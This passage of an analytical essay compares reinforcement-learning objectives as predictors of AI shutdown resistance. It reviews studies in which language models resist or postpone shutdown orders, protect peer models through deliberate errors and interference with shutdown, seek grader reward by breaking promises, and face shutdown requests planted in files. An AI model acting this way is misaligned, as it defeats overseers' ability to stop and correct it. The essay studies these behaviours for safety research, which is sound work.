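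The same issue arises in robotics. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, note that Hopper cannot stand up after a fall. They left it out of their experiments without resets because no algorithm can guarantee a good policy if a mistake during learning can trap the agent. In other experiments, they reset Hopper after each fall, so the failure was only temporary.

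### Robots that fall and start again

Wan and colleagues tested how agents behave when the reward after a reset counts, using five simulated robots whose task was to move forward as fast as possible. A robot that was about to fall or had flipped over received a reward of −10 and returned to a starting position. In the continuing version of each task, the agent learned from rewards both before and after the reset, while in the episodic version it learned only from those before. The researchers trained four standard algorithms ten times on each task, for 3 million steps per run, and then ran the learned policies for 10,000 steps in the continuing version.

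The table gives the average results for soft actor-critic (SAC) on the three robots that the experimenters reset when they were about to fall.

| Robot | Reward per step, continuing training | Reward per step, episodic training | Resets, continuing training | Resets, episodic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.20 | 3.96 | 52.3 | 11.0 |
| Humanoid | 8.01 | 6.16 | 163.5 | 1.4 |
| Walker2d | 5.79 | 5.01 | 91.1 | 23.9 |

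Continuing training led to more resets in 11 of the 12 combinations of the four algorithms with these robots, usually with higher reward. The agents moved more aggressively and fell more often. For Humanoid, the penalties for the additional resets were only about 0.16 per step, and the reward per step rose by 1.85 even after subtracting them. The other two robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, showed no such increase in resets.

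This fits the restart calculation. With episodic training at γ = 0.99, a robot that earns 6 per step would lose as much as 600 in discounted reward by falling, because the algorithm assigns zero value to everything after the episode ends. With continuing training, it would lose 10 in reward and a little time getting back up to speed. The simulator restarts the robot in both cases, so the difference in behaviour comes from how the algorithm accounts for the restart.

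Raising the penalty for resets usually made the agents avoid them. When Wan and colleagues increased it from 1 to 100, the number of resets for Humanoid with SAC fell from 215 to 2, and the reward per step, excluding penalties, hardly changed. For Walker2d with SAC, the number of resets rose from 76 to 198, but it varied so much between runs that the increase may be noise.

These robots had no off switch to disable, and no human ordered them to stop. The experiments test only part of the theory, that an agent will more readily risk ending an episode if the reward after a restart counts toward its objective. They don't show whether a more capable agent would recognise a human shutdown order as the same kind of event.

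Other results from Wan and colleagues suggest caution in using optimal policies to predict what trained agents will do. In one set of tasks, agents could reset themselves at any time. An optimal agent would reset when it was stuck, but with Humanoid all four algorithms did considerably worse than when the experimenters set the reset rule. One algorithm's final policy earned less reward than random actions earned under the experimenters' rule. In a different set of tasks with no resets, adding random resets often improved learning because they moved agents out of bad positions they had failed to escape.

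Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered performance in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, although some differences were within the noise. Swimmer was the main exception, with large improvements for two algorithms. A higher γ can make learning less accurate in practice, even though in theory it can only help an agent that cares about the long run. Near γ = 1, most of a state's discounted value is the gain divided by 1 − γ, which is nearly the same for every state. Small errors in estimating this large shared amount can hide the differences that should guide the agent's choices. An agent with γ = 0.999 may therefore fail to disable a switch because it has learned badly, even if disabling is optimal at that γ.

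Adding 100 to every reward caused even more harm, although it doesn't change the ranking of policies in a continuing task. Reward centring removed that harm but only reduced the harm from a high discount factor.

### Is discounted reward a well-defined objective?

In 2019, Naik and colleagues made the more basic criticism, summarised by Kazemi and colleagues, that maximising discounted reward may not determine which policy a neural network should learn. In a small model, some policy has the highest discounted value from every starting state at once. A neural network may be unable to represent that policy, and among the policies it can represent, one may be better from some states and another from others.

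In the off-switch example, suppose an agent runs on one of two machines and cannot tell which. The switch fires with probability 0.01 per step on the first and 0.001 on the second. At γ = 0.99 and with a penalty of 10 for disabling the switch, disabling it is 38.75 better than leaving it alone on the first machine and about 2 worse on the second. The agent has to use the same rule on both machines, and neither disabling the switch nor leaving it alone is best on both.

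One reply is to specify how often the agent starts in each state and maximise the average discounted value over those starts. In the example, the agent should then disable the switch if more than about 5% of its runs start on the first machine. Kazemi and colleagues object that behaviour in a continuing task shouldn't depend on where the agent started. This objection is weaker for episodic training, because the resets already determine how often the agent starts in each state.

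A second reply is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. Call the weighted average discounted value J. The long-run distribution of states is the same one step later, so

J = g + γJ, and therefore J = g/(1 − γ).

Here g is the policy's gain. Since 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, maximising J is the same as maximising average reward, and the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. In the two-machine example with a permanent off state and q = 0, the agent would accept any one-time penalty to disable the switch, even if it almost always started on the second machine.

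Kazemi and colleagues also consider raising γ until the discounted optimum is Blackwell optimal. This can work when the best action is clearly better than the alternatives, but the required γ depends on the unknown environment, and many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. Discounted training is still meaningful despite the criticism, but two agents with the same rewards and the same γ can face different objectives if their designers weight the states differently.

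### Training agents to be neutral about run length

The methods so far change how an agent values shutdown. Thornley and colleagues instead try to train agents that prefer better runs to worse ones of the same length but have no preference between runs of different lengths. They call this pattern Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). By their definition, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses randomly.

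The training method is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent repeatedly plays the same small game, and can press a button to delay the end. It cannot remember which lengths it chose before. In round i, it receives

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

for a coin of value c. Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in both of the first two rounds has its third-round reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long run again and by 1.11 if it chooses the short one. Since it cannot remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing each length with equal probability. Dividing by m prevents the long run from being more attractive just because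 it offers more coins.

Thornley and colleagues tested this with a simple learning algorithm in a grid where the button doubled the run from four steps to eight. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of run length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Agents trained with DReST averaged 0.99, compared with 0.20 for agents trained on the coins alone. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collects given the length it has chosen. Usefulness was 0.90 with DReST and 0.94 without it.

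In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. With two standard algorithms, neutrality on the test grids was 0.75 and 0.77 with DReST and 0 without it. When two lengths are available, an agent scores 0.75 if it chooses one of them about 79% of the time. Usefulness was also higher with DReST, at 0.74 compared with 0.67 and 0.64, although the agents trained without DReST did better on the training grids. The researchers suggest that random choices helped prevent the networks from overfitting.

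An agent that chooses at random whether to press a delay button might also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that real choices change the probabilities of different run lengths, and that a sensible agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to shift those probabilities. They compare an agent that would to a person who decides to flip a coin and then pays to bias the coin.

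In the running example with q above 0, such an agent would compare its options at each possible length. If shutdown comes after n steps, leaving the switch alone is worth n and disabling it is worth n − 11, so the agent leaves it alone, however patient it is. This comparison leaves out one-step runs, which are possible only if the agent leaves the switch alone. If q = 0, disabling the switch leads to a run that never ends, so the two options have no possible length in common. POST then implies only that the agent has no preference between them, and it may disable the switch at random. Thornley and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every way of resisting shutdown has a better alternative with the same possible lengths.

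Cullen and colleagues also tested the prediction about accepting lower scores to change the chance of an early shutdown on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their later post, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, gives an example in which a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 4 and a 40% chance of a late one with a score of 9. The model can change these chances to 30% and 70%, but this lowers both scores by 1. The change raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so an agent that maximises expected score would make it, while a neutral agent would not.

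After DReST training, Qwen's average probability of paying to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The training examples involved only fixed run lengths, so this is some evidence that neutrality generalises. But the models were answering multiple-choice questions about hypothetical shutdowns. In an earlier test with a smaller model, the rate of choosing to influence a human overseer fell from 91% to 47%, close to the 50% expected from choosing between the two options at random.

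Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying taxes whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent similarly does as well as it can at each length, but ignores that it could do more by choosing a longer run. If pressing the button gives access to more coins, an ordinary agent presses it every time and a neutral agent only half the time.

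Thorstad points out that the number of coins lost this way has no upper limit, because the longer run could contain any number of them. But an agent that splits its choices evenly between two lengths and plays each perfectly still collects, on average, at least half as many coins as one that always chooses the better length. With an even split among k lengths, the guarantee falls to 1/k. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't include this loss. They chose it because scoring agents on total coins would reward a preference for longer runs.

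One control test suggests that DReST training can make an agent give up more than the theory requires. After this training, Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every run length. A neutral agent should influence shutdown in that case, and the trained Qwen model did favour doing so. The loss that Thorstad describes would matter less if operators chose the length of each run, since the agent could not then pass up a longer one. It would matter more for an agent that has to judge for itself when a task needs more time.

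## Language-model agents in shutdown tests

A language model first learns to predict text. Laboratories then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward based on a grader's score. Researchers have given such models many thousands of shutdown notices and orders, so the predictions about timing can be compared with data.

### How laboratories reward language models

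In the usual formulation, the state is all the text so far and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-answer token. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1, and that in many of them the only reward comes at the end. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also describes γ = 1 as common practice.

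Agents that use tools have longer episodes, in which they repeatedly write a command and read the result. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent receives a single reward at the end of this exchange. *SAPO* (2026) models the same arrangement as a finite-horizon Markov decision process. Episodes in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) end when the agent stops or reaches a limit on turns or text length. For extremely long tasks, *KLong* (2026) ends each attempt at a time limit, which it extends in stages.

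If rewards are discounted per token at γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer keeps only about 0.004% of its value. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this decay as one reason why a γ below 1 is impractical for language models. Discounting also normally creates an incentive to finish early, but *GEM* (2025) notes that this incentive is incompatible with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task.

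A few researchers have discounted per turn, using other algorithms or their own adjustments. In one GEM experiment, a small model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. With smaller discount factors, it took fewer turns, approaching the about 5.6 that binary search needs. *ProCredit* (2026) compared γ = 0.95 per turn with γ = 1 on harder tasks. The agents trained with γ = 0.95 again took fewer turns, but they succeeded less often on tasks of medium and high difficulty, which need more turns. So discounting changes how long a language-model agent keeps working, although most training doesn't use it.

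Some models are also trained further after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO to train specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It then trained the final model to match the next-token probabilities of more than ten of these specialists on text that the final model had generated itself. This last stage, called on-policy distillation, includes no reward for completing a task. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then distillation as the standard recipe.

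None of these papers shows how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI trained the models in the tests below. But together they make it natural to assume, at first, that the models were trained in episodes of limited length, with undiscounted reward on completion.

### What an agent that maximised this reward would do

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for completing its task and nothing if it stops early. It receives an order to shut down when it has n turns of work left and a probability s of success. Defying the order carries an immediate penalty of 0.1. The table gives the value of s above which the agent defies the order.

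| Criterion | 10 turns left | 40 turns left |
|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon, γ = 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Blackwell | 10% | 10% |
| Discounted, γ = 0.95 per turn | 17% | 78% |
| Average reward, later tasks included | 35% | Never defies |
| Average reward, this task only | No prediction | No prediction |

The finite-horizon agent and the Blackwell-optimal agent both defy the order whenever s exceeds 0.1, regardless of how long the rest of the work takes. If s is exactly 0.1, the Blackwell-optimal agent obeys, because it would incur the penalty before it received the reward. The discounting agent defies the order only when s exceeds 0.1/0.95ⁿ, so it is more likely to defy the order when little work remains.

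The average-reward figures depend on what happens after shutdown. If nothing follows, every policy has a gain of 0. Suppose instead that a new task begins after each shutdown, similar orders recur, and the agent usually earns 0.025 per turn. Each turn spent on the old task then forgoes 0.025 of reward from other work, so the agent defies the order only if s exceeds 0.1 + 0.025n. A length penalty of 0.025 per turn would have the same effect on a finite-horizon agent. Such penalties are fairly common, and the DeepSeek-V4 specialists had different ones for different amounts of reasoning.

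Here γ = 1, but the agent's rewards are summed only until the episode ends, so it has no reason to care whether anyone switches it off, replaces it or deletes it afterwards. The results for γ close to 1 don't apply to it, because they come from models where reward continues forever and an extremely patient agent would give up almost anything to keep running.

How the grader treats unfinished work can reverse the prediction about timing. *Explore More, Drift Less* distinguishes a reward for passing every test of a program from a reward for the share of tests passed. If the grader rewards the share passed and scores the program as it stands at shutdown, an agent that expects to pass nine tests out of ten gives up 0.7 by stopping after passing two, but only 0.1 by stopping after passing eight. It should therefore become more willing to stop as it proceeds, like the agent with per-step reward.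 In KLong, a judge scores the work even when the time limit cut it short, but some methods in the survey give no reward to an answer that exceeds its limit. Training on both kinds of task could leave a model without a consistent estimate of how much reward an interruption loses.

### A shutdown notice during a maths test

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials for their paper *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. As Thorstad describes the set-up, each model worked through a list of maths problems and had to request each new one. Partway through, it learned that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model still went on to answer later problems.

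Without an instruction to allow shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message included such an instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67%. Adding that this should take priority over any other instruction lowered it to 2%.

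An agent rewarded for completing problems would often resist shutdown when it had no instruction about it, since the problems were simple and shutdown prevented it from finishing them. The effect of wording is harder to attribute to any of the four criteria. Adding a sentence about priority changes neither the number of problems left nor the chance of solving them, yet it took Grok 4 from resisting in most trials to hardly ever resisting. The sentence could affect a reward maximiser by changing what it expects a grader to reward. It could equally affect a model that is trying to follow instructions and has received two that conflict.

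The models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction not to interfere with shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found this surprising. They reported that some models interfered up to 97% of the time despite the explicit instruction. The discounting criteria explain the effect of placement only if the model expects a different reward depending on where an instruction appears.

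In a 2025 follow-up, which Thorstad also summarises, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind made the instructions clearer still. They told three leading models that shutdown took precedence and explained what compliance involved, and none of them resisted. The result was the same when the models also learned that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, and when the order came only after they had submitted their answers.

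These results fit an agent that cares about nothing beyond its current task, and they are evidence against a strong general drive to survive. They do not rule out a weak one. In earlier versions of the maths test, which had less forceful instructions, models resisted shutdown more when warned that they would never run again. A clear enough instruction may therefore outweigh a weak drive to survive.

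Thorstad draws a stronger conclusion from the same evidence. He points out that the models were tested on a single task, that it involved no significant harm, and that one model out of thirteen accounted for most of the resistance. The last point is right only for trials with an instruction in the user's message. Without any instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and users cannot be relied on to mention shutdown in every task.

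### Stop orders inserted into recorded work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested how models respond to a direct order to shut down in a much wider range of situations. They took a recording of an agent at work, cut it at a chosen point, inserted a shutdown request and observed what a model did next. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or check whether a trusted operator had signed the request.

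The recordings came from 50 bug-fixing tasks in open-source software (the SWE-bench Verified benchmark), 50 command-line tasks (the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark) and 50 real sessions between developers and AI assistants (SWE-chat). Each of the seven models received six differently worded shutdown requests at ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed or refused the shutdown, or proposed more work on the task. They blocked any such work, so the figures measure only the models' decisions.

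| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These rates are far below those in the maths test without an instruction. The models here are newer, but they were also given an explicit order and a recognised way to stop. The low rates make the models look slightly more compliant than they were, because some replies neither stopped nor continued the work, and Biyani and colleagues counted these separately. Such replies made up 20% of DeepSeek's total on Terminal-Bench, more than twice its rate of non-compliance.

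The test also covers only half of the shutdown problem. An agent that persuaded its operators never to send a request would score as fully compliant. The earlier example with completion reward showed that an agent could leave an off switch alone and still refuse a direct order, so a low rate on one measure doesn't guarantee a low rate on the other.

### What the models gave as reasons

A separate AI system classified the reasons models gave for continuing. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious and 22% prioritized the task. On SWE-bench, 52% gave no justification, 14% claimed the work was nearly finished and 12% prioritized the task. On SWE-chat, the most common reason was prioritizing the task, at 26%. A further 19% said they accepted the order but chose the option to postpone it, which may be a mistake about the available commands more than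 resistance.

An agent's doubt about who sent a shutdown order is a problem for any test of the theory. If the agent gives the order only a 30% chance of being genuine, and expects to lose the 0.1 for defiance only if it is, its expected loss is 0.03, so it would defy the order at a much lower chance of success than an agent that was sure the order was genuine. Before Biyani and colleagues added the signature check, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 47.5% for Qwen, 29.1% for Kimi and 23.0% for Fable 5. Some of that caution was useful. When the researchers hid 32 shutdown requests in files and other data that the agents read during their tasks, Gemini obeyed 26, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none.

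Being able to check whether the request was genuine did not remove the doubt completely. Most of the Terminal-Bench responses that called the request suspicious came from Qwen, and few of them used the check. An agent that wanted to maximise reward would normally check if the answer could change its decision and checking took almost no effort. Models had already received confirmation that the request was genuine in 61% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. In one case, Kimi confirmed a request and then postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

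The tests also varied the wording of the request. In one version, the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. This version produced the least non-compliance on all three sets of recordings, between 0.3% and 1.1%. That result fits an agent motivated by completion reward, which would have nothing left to gain by continuing, but it also fits an agent that cared only about what the team wanted. In the runs without a signature check, non-compliance was lowest for a different version, an emergency halt from a human overseer.

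One version of the shutdown message warned the agent that it had used 95% of its token budget and explicitly ordered it to stop. It often had the opposite effect, and some models treated it as a deadline. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This version produced the most non-compliance on SWE-bench, and on both benchmarks when there was no signature check. A finite-horizon agent would also hurry if it learned that few steps remained, so the model may have misread the order as information about its horizon.

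### Does resistance rise or fall during a task?

The earlier predictions were that resistance rises with the chance of finishing if the agent is rewarded for completion, and falls as the end approaches if it is rewarded for each step. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% just after the middle, then fell to 1.9%. On SWE-chat, it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%.

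The SWE-bench results at first appear to support the prediction for completion reward, and the Terminal-Bench results appear to partly support the one for per-step reward. Biyani and colleagues give figures for each model and reason, which allow a closer check. The rows below that leave out a model are simple averages over the other six.

| Non-compliance | First tenth | Just after the middle | Last tenth |
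|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, all models | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench, without DeepSeek | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Terminal-Bench, all models | 4.0% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, without Qwen | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Terminal-Bench, without responses that called the request suspicious | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.6% |

On SWE-bench, DeepSeek accounts for most of the rise. About 7 of 2,100 responses were non-compliant in the first tenth and 25 in the last, and 13 of the additional 18 came from DeepSeek. The rate still rises without DeepSeek, but the increase is only about 5 responses. DeepSeek's last stage of training rewarded imitation, so any tendency to protect a completion reward must have come from its teacher models or from earlier stages.

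The stated reasons explain only part of the increase. Responses claiming that the work was nearly finished rose from none in the first tenth to 0.24% of all responses in the last, while responses that gave no justification rose from 0.05% to 0.77%. The unjustified responses could include some from models that valued completion without mentioning it, or from models that were continuing a familiar sequence of commands.

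On Terminal-Bench, the high non-compliance rate at the start comes almost entirely from Qwen responses that called the request suspicious. As such responses became rarer, Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% in the first tenth to 2.9% in the last. Excluding Qwen and excluding those responses give nearly the same curve, in which the rate triples by the middle and then halves. Per-step reward cannot explain the rise in the first half. Completion reward could explain both the rise and the fall if many agents had already finished their work by the last tenth, so that shutdown would no longer reduce their reward.

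The way each benchmark records a stop makes this explanation more plausible. On Terminal-Bench, the stop response includes a field that marks the task as complete, so an agent that had finished could stop and declare success at once. On SWE-bench, an agent that stopped could leave a finished repair unsubmitted, as Kimi's reply shows. The same agent might therefore resist late orders on SWE-bench but accept them on Terminal-Bench. This explanation is post hoc, though, and Biyani and colleagues did not test it.

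SWE-chat provides little evidence either way. Its average stayed flat because Qwen's rate fell from 6.3% to 4.4% while Kimi's and DeepSeek's each rose from 1.1% to about 3%. The requests came only between 10% and 90% of the way through each session, and another model had often done the earlier work. External AI judges put the average probability that a transcript was an evaluation at 0.85 for early requests and 0.74 for late ones, so a change over the session could reflect a change in how artificial the situation looked.

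The larger difficulty is that position in a recording measures neither elapsed time nor completed work, as Biyani and colleagues stress. An agent late in a failed attempt may have no chance of success. A better test would resume each recording many times from the point of interruption, without the shutdown order, and count how often the agent succeeded. If completion reward drives resistance, the resistance rate should follow this estimated chance of success more closely than it follows position.

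### Protecting another model

All the explanations so far involve something that the agent itself would gain or lose. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour that doesn't fit this pattern. The researchers told models about past interactions with another AI model, then gave them tasks that put this peer at risk of shutdown. Nobody instructed the models to protect it. All eight models tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes did, using methods such as deliberate errors and interference with shutdown. The rates reached 99% in some conditions.

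In a variant of the off-switch example, an agent can give up 10 units of reward to keep another agent running, and it receives nothing in return. Doing so lowers its total by 10 under the finite-horizon and Blackwell criteria, and under the discounted criterion at any γ. A one-time loss doesn't change average reward, so the average-reward criterion doesn't predict which option the agent will choose. Protecting the other agent is therefore not strictly better under any of these criteria.

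An agent might protect a peer because it expects help later. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found stronger effects with cooperative peers, which fits this explanation, but it also found effects when the model recognised the peer as uncooperative. A reward function that rewarded the agent for every step the peer ran would also predict these findings. That would explain the behaviour through the rewards, but would leave open how a model came to value protecting peers when nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

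The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that models may reproduce patterns in human writing, where people protect relatives and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Both explanations could also apply to a model's own shutdown. Models in the study showed stronger self-preservation when a peer was present, although the peer's presence added nothing to their reward. If imitating human behaviour contributes to self-preservation, measured resistance to shutdown will overstate the resistance that comes from maximising reward.

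### Do trained models pursue reward?

All four criteria assume an agent that tries to get reward, but reinforcement learning does not guarantee such an agent. It makes actions more likely if they led to high reward, whatever process inside the model produced them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing Turner, that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward at all.

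Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it takes its grader into account and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they changed that belief by training two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

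They applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On a wider set of coding tests, late versions also followed the grader's supposed style preferences more often than early ones, while the effect of contrasts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

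This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking. It comes from coding-related tasks, however, and Højmark and colleagues warn that the same model could seek reward in one context and not in another. The versions they tested were also not the released o3 used in the maths test. Still, a model that will break a promise because it believes a grader rewards completion might well ignore a shutdown notice for the same reason.

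A reward-seeking model maximises the reward it expects, which may differ from what its training rewarded. OpenAI describes models that correctly recognised an alignment test but wrongly concluded that the grader wanted them to follow every instruction. To predict what a reward-seeking model will do when told to stop, we would therefore need to know both its discounting criterion and its beliefs about the grader.

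The opposing view is that reward shapes habits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a small artificial policy trained by GRPO. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but some actions also had a trait that correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If persistence usually accompanies success in training, a model could similarly learn to keep working through interruptions without assessing the value of finishing.

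Habit would explain why so many SWE-bench responses carried on without a stated reason, and why small changes in wording matter so much. It supports few firm predictions about timing, because a habit can depend on any feature of a situation. The evidence for it from shutdown tests is also indirect, because a model may reason about its grader without writing this down. Højmark and colleagues cite a study in which altering Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

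Whether training produces reward-seeking or more specific habits may depend on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning competes with behaviours that earn reward without it. Reasoning about the reward works in more environments than a specific habit does, so more diverse training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several goals that training could favour in this way, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

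Reward-seeking need not increase resistance to shutdown, because a model that expects its grader to reward stopping will stop in a test or in any situation it believes is a test. The evaluator METR, whose findings Højmark and colleagues cite, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Yet in tests by Biyani and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always obeyed shutdown requests, as did Fable 5 when it could check the signature.

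The method of Højmark and colleagues could separate these explanations. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which graders reward finishing despite a shutdown order, and another on documents in which graders reward stopping. They would then give both copies the same shutdown order at points where the chance of success was known. If the model seeks reward, the two copies should behave differently, and the copy that expects a reward for finishing should resist more when the chance of success is higher. If the model persists out of habit, both copies should behave much the same.
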